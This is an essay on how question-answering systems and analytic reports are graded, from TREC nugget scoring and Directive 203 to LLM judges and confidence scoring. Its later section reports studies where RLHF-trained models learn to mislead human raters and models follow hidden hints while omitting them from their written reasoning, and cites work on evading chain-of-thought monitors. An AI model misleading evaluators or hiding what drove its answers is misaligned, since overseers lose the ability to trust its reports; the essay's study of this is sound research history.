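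NIST tried this in 2006 with nine sets of judgments from eight assessors, one of whom judged twice. Averaged over all the questions, the systems' pyramid scores had a correlation of 0.987 with their single-assessor scores, so the extra votes added little for organisers who only wanted to rank systems. For individual questions the correlation was 0.870, and in 16.4% of cases the pyramid gave a score above zero where the single assessor had given zero. The extra votes were therefore more useful to developers, who could now tell a near miss from a useless reply.

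Dang and colleagues acknowledged that a vote among eight people doesn't represent what any one reader wants. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) tested whether this mattered by using the same judgments to score each reply separately for each assessor, then averaging the scores. The results were almost identical to those from the vote.

The pyramid did not reduce the work in the third step, in which someone has to compare every reply with every nugget. Lin and Demner-Fushman had already written a program, POURPRE, to approximate this step, and its scores correlated well with the assessors'.

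### Handing the method to a language model

In 2024 TREC opened a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system has found. Answers could run to 400 words, and the organisers went back to the 2003 method to mark them. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) quoted Voorhees's instructions to assessors and gave "minimal reinvention of the wheel" as the main advantage of building on them.

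The earlier and later work also share authors. Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo co-wrote the pyramid proposal, the 2006 TREC overview and the 2024 report. Hoa Trang Dang, who had written the 2005 and 2006 overviews with colleagues, was an author of the full study (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025). This is the strongest kind of documented inheritance, because there is an explicit citation, the authors overlap, and NIST's assessors still do the human marking. Dina Demner-Fushman, the other author of the pyramid proposal, has also applied automatic nuggets to medical answers (Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman, 2025).

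The organisers' program, AutoNuggetizer, follows the old steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads documents relevant to the question and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets of up to 12 words each. It labels them vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. The model then reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. It no longer includes a length penalty, so it measures only recall.

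*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared this with human marking on 45 runs. For 36 questions, NIST's assessors edited nuggets that the model had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For another 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. At that rate, the track's 301 questions would have needed about 750 hours before anyone marked an answer. The human lists had about 14 nuggets each, around 60% of them vital, so questions with only one or two vital nuggets should have been much rarer than in 2005.

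To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On Kendall's τ, identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The fully automatic ranking and the one based on edited nuggets had a τ of 0.887, which means they agree on about 94% of pairs if there are no ties. With nuggets that people had written from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. The smaller number of questions explains part of the drop, since τ for 20 of the edited questions was 0.826. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from assessors staying close to the model's draft when they had one.

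Agreement was much weaker when the researchers ranked the systems on each question separately, with τ averaging 0.490 in the comparison with edited nuggets. The average rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and the model only did the matching. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that the automatic method can rank systems but is inadequate for finding faults in individual answers.

The 2025 track used longer requests, and NIST's assessors could cover only 22 of the 105 requests. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern on the main score. Agreement with people was weakest when models did everything, better when people chose the relevant documents, and best when people also edited the nuggets and left only the matching to a model.

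*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write each nugget as a question with a set of acceptable answers, rather than as a statement. Statements giving the height of the Statue of Liberty as "305 feet" and "93 meters" would be two nuggets, but here both are answers to one question. This is useful when the documents are in several languages. On one 2025 TREC track, rankings from these nuggets had a τ of 0.734 with rankings from human-written nuggets when a model did the matching for both. With rankings from people who wrote the nuggets and did the matching themselves, τ was only 0.505.

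In Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), a model picks the better of two answers, and the program extracts nuggets from the pairs in which a highly ranked answer won.

### Rubrics

Many current benchmarks grade long answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations and gave each criterion a point value. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets. Some criteria carry negative points, so harmful advice lowers the score.

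Like a nugget list, a rubric splits one hard judgment into many easy ones, and its points set how much each one counts, as the pyramid's weights do. But nuggets are pieces of information, while a criterion can concern anything about a reply, such as whether it asks a necessary question. TREC's assessors also wrote their lists after reading the systems' replies, so a system could earn credit for something useful that the assessor hadn't thought of. A rubric that experts write in advance gives no credit for such additions, though it is easier to reuse on new systems.

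TREC's influence on rubrics from information retrieval research is documented. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) traces nuggets to TREC and builds on a rubric-based grader that she and Naghmeh Farzi published in 2024. HealthBench and similar tests from AI companies resemble TREC's method, but this doesn't show that they derive from it, since examiners were marking essays against lists of points long before 2003.

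Language models have also made it practical to count every claim in a reply, which NIST's assessors could not do. FActScore, a 2023 method that Pradeep and colleagues discuss, checks a machine-written biography by breaking it into small facts and calculating the percentage that a source supports. This percentage measures precision without using length as a substitute, so a false statement lowers the score because it is false.

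### The case against machine judges

High agreement on a ranking can hide a lot of error, partly because some pairs of systems are easy to rank. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz examined a case where human and automatic assessments of 75 systems agreed with a τ of 0.89, and removed the weaker systems step by step. Among the best 20, τ was 0.51, so the automatic method put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The method was least reliable at comparing the leading systems, which is the comparison developers mostly care about.

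Li and colleagues answer that *DoGMaTiQ* holds up. When they kept only the run that each team had marked as its highest priority, 12 in all, τ hardly changed, at 0.748. As they acknowledge, this is a different test from Clarke and Dietz's. A weak team's highest-priority run may still be weak, so the 12 runs could include many pairs that are easy to rank.

A machine judge's scores are less dependable than the order in which it ranks systems. In the 2025 RAG track, NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 each matched the same edited nuggets to answers from the same 20 runs. Every run scored higher with GPT-4.1, by about 0.09 on average. The assessors' top run scored 0.39 with them and 0.48 with GPT-4.1, which ranked a different run first. The year before, Pradeep and colleagues had found GPT-4o slightly stricter than the assessors. No fixed correction therefore applies, and a machine judge's score is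 of little use for comparison with a human-marked score or a pass mark that people set.

*Unjamming Deferrals*, a small study from November 2026, found a similar result with a newer judge. It tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, and GPT-5.4 and human raters each marked the answers from 0 to 2. The average marks for sticking to the source text were nearly equal, at 1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from people, but GPT-5.4 gave higher marks for correctness, averaging 1.44 against 1.24. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.40 for sticking to the source text and only 0.14 for correctness.

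Better models may reduce these errors, and the models used in the TREC studies are well behind the best of late 2026. Dietz's main objection would still apply, however. She argues that a model judging another model's work may give higher scores to text that sounds like its own, so the scores partly measure similarity to the judge.

Ten runs in the 2025 track that Li and colleagues studied came from Crucible, a system that drafts nuggets first and then writes its answer from them. Dietz, Li and colleagues describe it in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, and they built it with Meta's Llama models. When Li and colleagues also used Llama to write the nuggets for scoring, Crucible's scores rose sharply. The τ between the resulting ranking of systems and the ranking from human-written nuggets was 0.319, compared with 0.734 when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the nuggets. Llama's nuggets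 were also less tailored to the person asking, which may explain some of the difference. Using a different model as judge is a sensible precaution, but it stops working once an entrant uses that model too. Li and colleagues expect the same problem if Crucible ran on Claude and Claude also wrote the scoring nuggets.

Asking people to check the machine's decisions may not help much. Dietz warns that reviewers who see the model's judgment first tend to agree with it, which she calls rubber-stamping. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of this. NIST assessors judged whether cited passages supported the sentences in an answer. They agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they could see its judgment. The two conditions used different questions, so the gap may have other causes. The assessors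 may also have used the model's judgment to catch their own mistakes.

The human assessors also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed and gave them to another person, who hadn't seen either judgment. For the questions on which the assessors had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and apparently sometimes relied on what they already knew about the subject. A single extra judge can't settle who was right, but the result weakens the assumption that GPT-4o is wrong whenever it disagrees with an assessor.

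Dietz proposes dividing the work between an expert and a model. The expert reads some answers with the systems' names hidden, highlights what matters, and sorts it into "nuggets" that an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model may tidy the wording and then looks for the nuggets in all the answers, but it can't add any of its own. The "avoid" category deals with the 2003 method's leniency towards false statements. Dietz describes a working prototype but doesn't report a trial of whether it produces better scores.

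Her division leaves the matching to the model, but matching also introduces error. When Li and colleagues used human-written nuggets and automated only the matching, τ with fully human marking was 0.578. It fell only to 0.505 when a model also wrote the nuggets. Machine matching did better in the 2024 RAG results, so the amount of error probably depends on the model and the task. Evaluators who adopt this division would still need to check a sample of the matches by hand.

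### "Unsupported" and citation checking

In 2005, a factoid answer earned no credit if it came with the wrong document. Nugget scoring was laxer. Systems still had to submit a document number with every string, but the procedure Voorhees and Dang describe for nuggets does not require an assessor to open the document. Pradeep and colleagues also scored nuggets without checking documents in 2024, and said their first results did not account for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They left the question of whether documents supported the answers to a separate study by Thakur and colleagues.

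In that study, each sentence of an answer could cite passages. A judge scored the first cited passage 1 if it fully supported the sentence, 0.5 if it partly supported it, and 0 if it gave no support. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations the judge checked, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences. For example, if an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partly supporting citation, and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50. One run in the track scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, because many of its sentences had no citations.

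TREC's assessors used "unsupported" only for correct answers, whereas the new scale applies to every sentence, true or false. It also includes partial support, to allow for sentences that make several claims.

Thakur and colleagues say their 2024 scale follows earlier RAG evaluations, and they take their two measures from a 2023 study of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang. They cite no paper from the original question answering track, although Lin co-wrote both the track's 2006 overview and the new study. The requirement remained for TREC's factoid questions, lapsed when answers grew longer, and returned through research on search engines.

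By 2025 one TREC track, RAGTIME, was again scoring correctness and support together. Systems in the track write reports from news in several languages. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a nugget counts only if the report states it correctly and grounds it in a citation.

The support scale does not preserve the 2006 distinction between locally and globally correct answers. Judges rate only whether the cited passage supports the sentence. A 1987 article would fully support a sentence that calls Reagan the president, and none of the scale's three levels lets a judge record that the article is out of date.

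## Grading inference and reasoned reports

A system can give the right answer for a bad reason, and a grader who checks only the answer will miss this. The intelligence programs tried two ways of grading the reasoning itself. AQUAINT researchers split reasoning into single steps and asked whether a short text supports a conclusion. CREATE and later REASON focused on whole reports and the quality of their reasoning from evidence.

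### Does the text support the conclusion?

AQUAINT's second phase included a pilot test of what the program called knowledge-based inference. A system read a short passage, often a single sentence, and answered a question about it with yes, no or unknown. The original answer key also recorded whether each answer followed strictly or only plausibly from the passage, and whether it depended on knowledge of language or of the world.

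The teams in the program supplied the questions. Stanford University's *Applying First-Order Theorem Proving to PARC Data-set* lists those from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), many of which depend on who vouches for a claim. In one item, a newspaper reports that Robert Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty. The question is whether he sold them, and the correct answer is "yes" because the writer presents the sale as established background. In the next item, the sale is part of what the newspaper reported, so the correct answer is "unknown". An analyst has to make the same distinction when reading a source who is quoting somebody else.

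Researchers disagreed about how strict such a test should be. In *Local Textual Inference*, written at PARC with AQUAINT funding, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) wanted test builders to define the kinds of inference they were testing. They distinguished three. An entailment must be true if the text is true, so if Bill murdered John, Bill killed John. A conventional implicature is something the writer takes for granted by choosing certain words. For example, "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits the writer to Bush being right. A conversational implicature is what a cooperative writer leads the reader to expect, but the writer can cancel it. Someone who says they had time to read a paper probably read it, but they could add that they played tennis instead.

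Zaenen and her colleagues accepted all three kinds, along with some shared knowledge, such as the calendar and the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq. They criticized the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a new shared test from PASCAL, a European research network. According to Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, the challenge's guidelines told annotators to accept conclusions that were very probable but not certain. The PARC researchers thought some of the resulting answers were wrong.

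Christopher Manning of Stanford defended the ordinary reader's judgment as the standard. The summary of his 2006 talk in the university's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the task as drawing the conclusions a human would, using whatever common sense that requires. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. As the title suggests, they answered that test builders can mark off a kind of inference without excluding it.

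The two standards give different verdicts on these pairs. The first comes from AQUAINT and the others from the RTE set that Zaenen and her colleagues criticised:

| Text | Conclusion | Strict reading | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Paulsons celebrated their 25th anniversary on June 14, 2004 | They got married on Flag Day, which is June 14 | Unknown, since they may have held the party on another date | Very likely |
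| Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain | A green card is now difficult to get | Unknown, since something can get harder and still be easy | True |
| A statement said to be from al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh | A US citizen working in Riyadh has been kidnapped | Unknown, since the claim may be false | True |

The ordinary reading of the first pair is sensible, and a system that refused to draw the conclusion would be tiresome to use. The third pair supports the PARC side. An analyst who reported an armed group's claim as fact would be making a serious mistake, but systems earned credit under the RTE answer key for doing the same.

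In early 2006, Stanford researchers including Manning relabelled the AQUAINT questions using five labels that allowed either standard: yes, likely, unknown, unlikely and no. "Likely" meant extremely likely. Two people labelled each question independently, then settled on a joint answer. According to Stanford, their independent labels matched on 251 of 356 questions, or 70.5%. Agreement rises to 89.3% if "yes" and "likely" count as one category and everything else as another, which is roughly the RTE standard. It is 82.9% if "yes" and "no" stay separate and the three labels between them are merged.

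The gap between those figures overstates how much more reliable ordinary reading is, because the first grouping has two categories and the second has three, and people agree more often when they have fewer choices. The published table of labels allows a fairer comparison, between a strict "yes" and everything else. The annotators agreed on 311 questions (87.4%) under that split, seven fewer than under the looser standard. Reliability therefore gives little reason to prefer either standard, and the choice depends on what a user would do with the conclusion.

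### From AQUAINT to later inference tests

PASCAL started the RTE challenges independently of AQUAINT. FraCaS, a European project, was a predecessor of both. In 1996 it published about 350 inference problems with the answers yes, no and don't know. The American programs still affected how RTE developed. Its second round turned some of TREC's questions and answers into pairs of texts, and people from AQUAINT helped change its scoring.

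The first three RTE rounds asked only whether a text supported a conclusion, so "no" covered both contradiction and lack of evidence. In 2007 Manning, Voorhees and Dan Moldovan, whose group had supplied questions for the AQUAINT pilot, added an optional task with three answers: yes, no and unknown. The next round adopted the idea, according to Stanford University's page for the task. NIST hosted RTE at its Text Analysis Conference from 2008 to 2011, according to ACL Wiki's *Recognizing Textual Entailment*. This inheritance is documented, since the same people were involved and the decision to adopt the change is on record, but the three answers go back at least to FraCaS.

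Systems were poor at spotting contradictions. In *Contradictions and Justifications*, Voorhees (2008) reports 12 sets of results on 800 pairs, 72 of them contradictions. Across all 12 sets, the systems gave the right answer for half of the supported conclusions but only 12% of the contradictions. When they labeled a pair a contradiction, the text more often supported the conclusion than contradicted it.

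NIST's assessors agreed with each other on 83% of the pairs. They differed over questions such as whether Hollywood counts as Los Angeles. Scoring the systems against one set of assessors' original answers reversed the order of the top two. Voorhees considered writing tighter rules to increase agreement, but she thought it unwise to impose an arbitrary definition when reasonable people disagree, and preferred to make the test larger.

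Later evidence supports her view that this disagreement is genuine. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that it often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context people saw. That is a problem for Manning's side too, because some pairs have no single answer that an ordinary reader would give.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli, Manning and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset large enough to train neural networks. It has more than half a million sentence pairs, in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. Their writing habits revealed the answers, much as question writers had revealed answers in SQuAD. Poliak reports that a program that never read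 the caption could score twice as high as one that always guessed the most common label. For instance, a sentence about somebody sleeping was usually a contradiction, since people in photographs tend to be doing something.

These tests no longer separate leading models. In January 2021, language models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes RTE pairs. The entailment question is still used to check other output. The 2024 TREC track used much the same judgment to assess whether a cited passage fully supported a sentence, with partial support as a category in place of contradiction.

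### Directive 203

An evaluator who checks each step can still miss that the writer overlooked a better explanation. US intelligence agencies have had common criteria for evaluating whole reports since 2007. The criteria are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI revised in 2015. The directive followed a 2004 law that required someone to review the quality of finished intelligence. The failures before the September 2001 attacks and in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons prompted both the law and the directive.

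The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for how analysts work. In plain words, a report should:

1. describe how good and how credible its sources and methods are;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgments;
3. separate information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
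4. consider alternative explanations or outcomes;
5. be relevant to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones, or why they haven't changed;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where these help.

Reviewers can rate most of these criteria, on a scale from poor to excellent, by reading the report. The exception is accuracy, because it may be years before anyone knows whether a judgment was right. The directive therefore calls for judgments precise enough to check later, and until then reviewers grade the argument behind them.

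The fifth standard considers the customer, whom most test questions leave out. TREC's relationship task did not measure this standard or several of the others. For example, a response with many vital nuggets scored well even if it never mentioned a rival explanation.

### CREATE's raters

Directive 203 rests on the assumption that different reviewers will give the same report similar marks. Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested this while developing SWARM, one of four systems that IARPA funded under CREATE. SWARM let a group draft and criticise a report together online. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters use criteria from the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Even after training, individual raters' scores had poor reliability, but averages across several raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers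 recommended at least three raters per report.

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness or odd preferences partly cancel another's. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an illustrative r of 0.4, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, and averaging ten gives about 0.87. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters like confident prose, averaging their scores will only make the effect of that preference more stable.

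In a second paper, *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (2019), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identified three assumptions that must hold for the directive's standards to work: reviewers can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The Melbourne experiments mainly concerned consistency. Close agreement among raters about which reports are well argued does not show that those reports are more often right.

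In *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques*, Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020) found that groups using SWARM, one of the CREATE systems, wrote better-reasoned reports than analysts working in their usual way.

Another CREATE team, led from Monash University, tested its system on problems with answers that could be worked out. BARD helps a group build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and use it to write a report. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. They expressed the difference as Glass's Δ:

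Δ = (average score with BARD − average score of the control group) / standard deviation of the control group

On the three problems, Δ ranged from 1.4 to 2.2. If the individuals' scores followed a bell curve, a Δ of 1.4 would mean that the average BARD team scored higher than about 92% of the individuals.

That is a very large effect, but a BARD team had six to nine members and its competitor was one person. A fair test of the software would also have included teams of the same size using office software. The researchers cite their own earlier experiment in which individuals using BARD's networks gained about 0.8, so the software probably accounts for much of the result. They also wrote the problems themselves to test probability and expose common fallacies, which should favor a tool that calculates probabilities. Few real intelligence questions come with the numbers such a calculation needs.

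### REASON

Steven Rieber, who managed CREATE and then REASON, told DefenseScoop that analysts had complained to him that structured techniques like these take up a lot of their time (*IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*). REASON was to work more like a grammar checker, commenting on a draft's strengths and gaps at the press of a button. In Rieber's example, the software finds a report that counts against the analyst's main claim, and the analyst lowers the stated confidence.

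According to Cooper (2023), each phase of the program was to have several testing cycles of about 20 problems each. Cooper gives three phases, while DefenseScoop gives two, lasting 24 and 18 months. Each problem consisted of an analytic question and a draft report, and the systems had to produce evidence and comments on the draft. Giving all the systems the same drafts avoids a difficulty in CREATE, where the quality of a report might depend more on its writers than on the software. But as Rieber pointed out, reasoning about complex issues has no formal rules like those of spelling and grammar, so people still have to judge whether a comment is correct and whether it would improve the report.

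Twenty problems is also a small sample. If two systems were equally good, one would beat the other on at least 14 of the 20 about 12% of the time, ignoring ties. Combining several cycles would make the comparison more reliable. No scores from the program appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the comments improved analysts' reports.

AI safety researchers had already tested a similar idea. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write criticisms of summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working without help. The aim was to let people supervise models whose work is too difficult to check unaided. The paper came out before REASON sought proposals, so REASON can't be its source and the two ideas are only similar.

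Rieber told DefenseScoop that software able to write whole reports better than analysts was "still a long way off". Two years later, AI companies were selling "deep research" products that search the web and write long reports with citations. Evaluators now had complete machine-written reports to grade, whether or not these were as good as an expert's.

### Grading what a machine writes

In the 2007 RTE exercise, NIST asked for explanations of systems' answers, and six of the 12 sets of results included a written justification for every answer. Six judges rated how understandable the justifications for 100 pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a justification scored at least 3, they also rated its correctness, which in practice meant how convincing it was.

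In one pair, the text said that Muybridge had developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope, and the conclusion was that he invented it. Every system correctly answered yes. One system's explanation was that whatever somebody develops they also manufacture, and that "manufacture" and "invent" mean roughly the same thing. Voorhees found that systems reached the right decision by faulty reasoning "uncomfortably often". The judges also disagreed widely. They gave another system's explanation of the same pair correctness scores of 3, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 2.

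Evaluating current models is easier in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what makes a step valid. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in models' solutions. They trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at a problem. The step grader's picks were correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other grader's.

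Grading the steps can also reveal weaknesses that are missed when only final answers are graded. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' full written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models they first tested did well in competitions that require only a numerical answer, but averaged under 5% on the proofs. That gap closed quickly, and by July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders also mark proofs.

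Research reports are closer to an analyst's work. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) sets 100 research tasks in 22 fields and has a language model grade each report on four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. A separate procedure checks whether the cited pages support the claims. The benchmark's only link to Directive 203 is that they cover much of the same ground, but the directive has separate standards for uncertainty, alternatives, and distinguishing evidence from assumption. On the benchmark's four dimensions, a report that is too confident in a weak conclusion may not lose marks unless the grader treats that as poor insight.

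### What a good argument is evidence of

There is a reasonable case for treating a well-argued report as a sign of good reasoning. A writer who sets out the evidence, assumptions and alternatives lets the reader look for mistakes, and setting them out convincingly is hard without having thought about the problem. The step-grading result offers some support, since better written steps in mathematics were associated with more correct answers. An intelligence customer may not need to know how the analyst reached a conclusion. If the evidence in the report supports the conclusion, it is no less well founded because the analyst started from a hunch.

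Grading reasoned reports depends on readers being able to tell a sound argument from a fluent one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after a model was trained on people's approval of its answers, people approved of its answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. Participants had only a few minutes for each answer. A reviewer with a day might do better, though many customers of intelligence reports have little more time than the participants did.

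NIST's judges in 2007 were harder to convince. They gave one system's justifications an average of 4.09 for being understandable but only 1.49 for being convincing. However, the judges could see the correct answer, and the explanations were short and often clumsy. Neither condition would hold for a reviewer reading a polished 20-page report on an open question.

A more serious difficulty for safety evaluation is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Current models often write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thought a particular option was correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their explanations, the models argued for the wrong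 option and almost never mentioned the hint. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the finding shows that graders can't assume a chain of thought is complete just because it is long and orderly.

The actual cause of an answer matters less to a customer who can check the evidence than to a safety evaluator, who needs to know it to predict what the model will do in other situations. A model that follows hints while writing respectable arguments will also follow them when they are harmful.

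The 2007 exercise also showed that pleasing readers can conflict with showing how a system reached its answers. NIST's judges strongly disliked seeing systems' internal workings, such as the scores from different components, but those scores were closer to the real cause of the answers than a tidy paragraph would have been. Developers who reward explanations for pleasing readers risk getting explanations that read well but reveal less about how the system reached its answers.

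Evaluators can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether its answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably didn't depend much on the written steps. The results varied greatly between tasks, and on most of them larger models depended less on their written reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found written reasoning more informative when a task was too hard for a model to do without it. An evaluator would therefore need to check, for each model and task, whether the model could have reached its answer without the written steps.

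## Scoring confidence and the decision not to answer

Besides explaining an answer, a system can estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Evaluators can check such estimates against results without knowing how the system reached them. Voorhees wanted systems to recognise when they didn't know an answer because, as Burger and colleagues also said, a wrong answer can be worse than none. An analyst who gets a wrong answer may stop looking for the right one.

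### Five hundred answers in order

In TREC's 2002 question answering test, each system gave one response to each of 500 questions. It then ranked the responses by its confidence in them, from highest to lowest, without having to state probabilities. A response was either an answer with a supporting document or NIL, meaning that the news collection contained no answer. NIL was correct for the 46 questions with no known answer.

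NIST graded the ordered list with the confidence-weighted score:

CWS = (1/N) × Σ (number correct in the first i responses / i)

N is the number of questions, and the sum covers every rank i from 1 to N. The score is the average, over all ranks, of the share of answers correct up to that rank. Suppose a system gets two of four questions right. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 0.67. If both right answers come first, the shares are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score rises to 0.79. If both come last, the score falls to 0.21. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 0.50 in all three cases.

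Ordering affected the results. A run called exactanswer scored 0.69 with 271 correct answers, ahead of pris2002, which scored 0.61 with 290. These were the second and third highest scores of the year, according to Teufel (2007) in *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*.

Xu, Licuanan and colleagues pointed out in *TREC2002 QA at BBN* that a system that orders its answers at random has an expected score equal to its accuracy. The highest possible score comes from putting every right answer first. For a long test, it is close to a × (1 + ln(1/a)), where a is the accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. For pris2002, the random baseline is 0.58 and the maximum is about 0.90, so its score of 0.61 was only about a tenth of the way up, little better than random ordering. The exactanswer run found fewer right answers but got almost halfway from its baseline of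 0.54 to its maximum of 0.87.

Developers at the time estimated confidence from past results. Xu and colleagues at the company BBN, for example, checked how often their system had been right on questions from earlier years. When a candidate answer fitted the question's verb, as the killer's name would in a question about who killed somebody, the system was right 49% of the time, compared with 23% otherwise. It was right on 39% of questions asking for a person and none asking for an animal. For questions with four important words, it was right 34% of the time if all four appeared near the answer and 10% if none did. The system's confidence in an answer was the average of the three figures that applied. If a question had four important words, a person's name that fitted the verb and appeared near all four therefore got (0.49 + 0.39 + 0.34)/3, or about 0.41.

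BBN also entered two runs that looked for answers on the web. The number of times an answer appeared in Google's summaries strongly predicted whether it was right. One run also checked whether the original system had found the same answer in the news collection. That run got slightly fewer questions right than the other (28.4% against 28.8%) but had a higher confidence-weighted score (0.499 against 0.468).

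### NIL answers

NIL meant that the collection contained no answer, a claim that could be wrong. The rules gave systems no way to say "I don't know," and Voorhees reports that many used NIL for that instead. They returned it when they had failed to find an answer, rather than when they were sure there was none, and so ranked it last.

NIST measured NIL responses separately. NIL precision is the share of a system's NIL responses that are correct, and NIL recall is the share of the unanswerable questions for which it returned NIL. The leading runs of 2002 did badly on these measures, except for the top-scoring run, from Language Computer Corporation. Teufel reports that only five systems had a NIL precision above 0.25 in 2001, and that later years were similar.

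The 2004 figures from Voorhees, for a test with 22 unanswerable questions out of 230, show several ways of doing badly. The counts below follow from the precision and recall she gives for each team's most accurate run:

| Team | NIL responses | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corporation | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| University of Wales, Bangor | 77 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
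| Saarland University | 62 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| MIT | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| IBM | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Bangor's system caught most of the unanswerable questions by returning NIL for a third of the test, while IBM's never returned NIL. In 2002, a University of Waterloo team had made nearly the same choice as IBM. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for that year, the Waterloo system treated every question as answerable and returned NIL only in rare circumstances.

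That was a sensible policy because the rules penalised a wrong answer no more than a wrong NIL. A system gained from answering NIL only when the answer was more likely to be missing than its best candidate was to be correct. Answers were missing for about 9% of the questions, so this would seldom have been the case. The low NIL scores therefore reflect the incentives as well as the difficulty of recognising a missing answer.

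### Ranking is not calibration

A system can earn a high confidence-weighted score with badly calibrated probabilities, because the score depends only on the order of its answers. Suppose two systems give the same two answers in the same order, the first right and the second wrong. One assigns them probabilities of 99% and 98%, and the other assigns 51% and 2%. Both score 0.75, but someone who relied on the first system would have been almost certain of a wrong answer.

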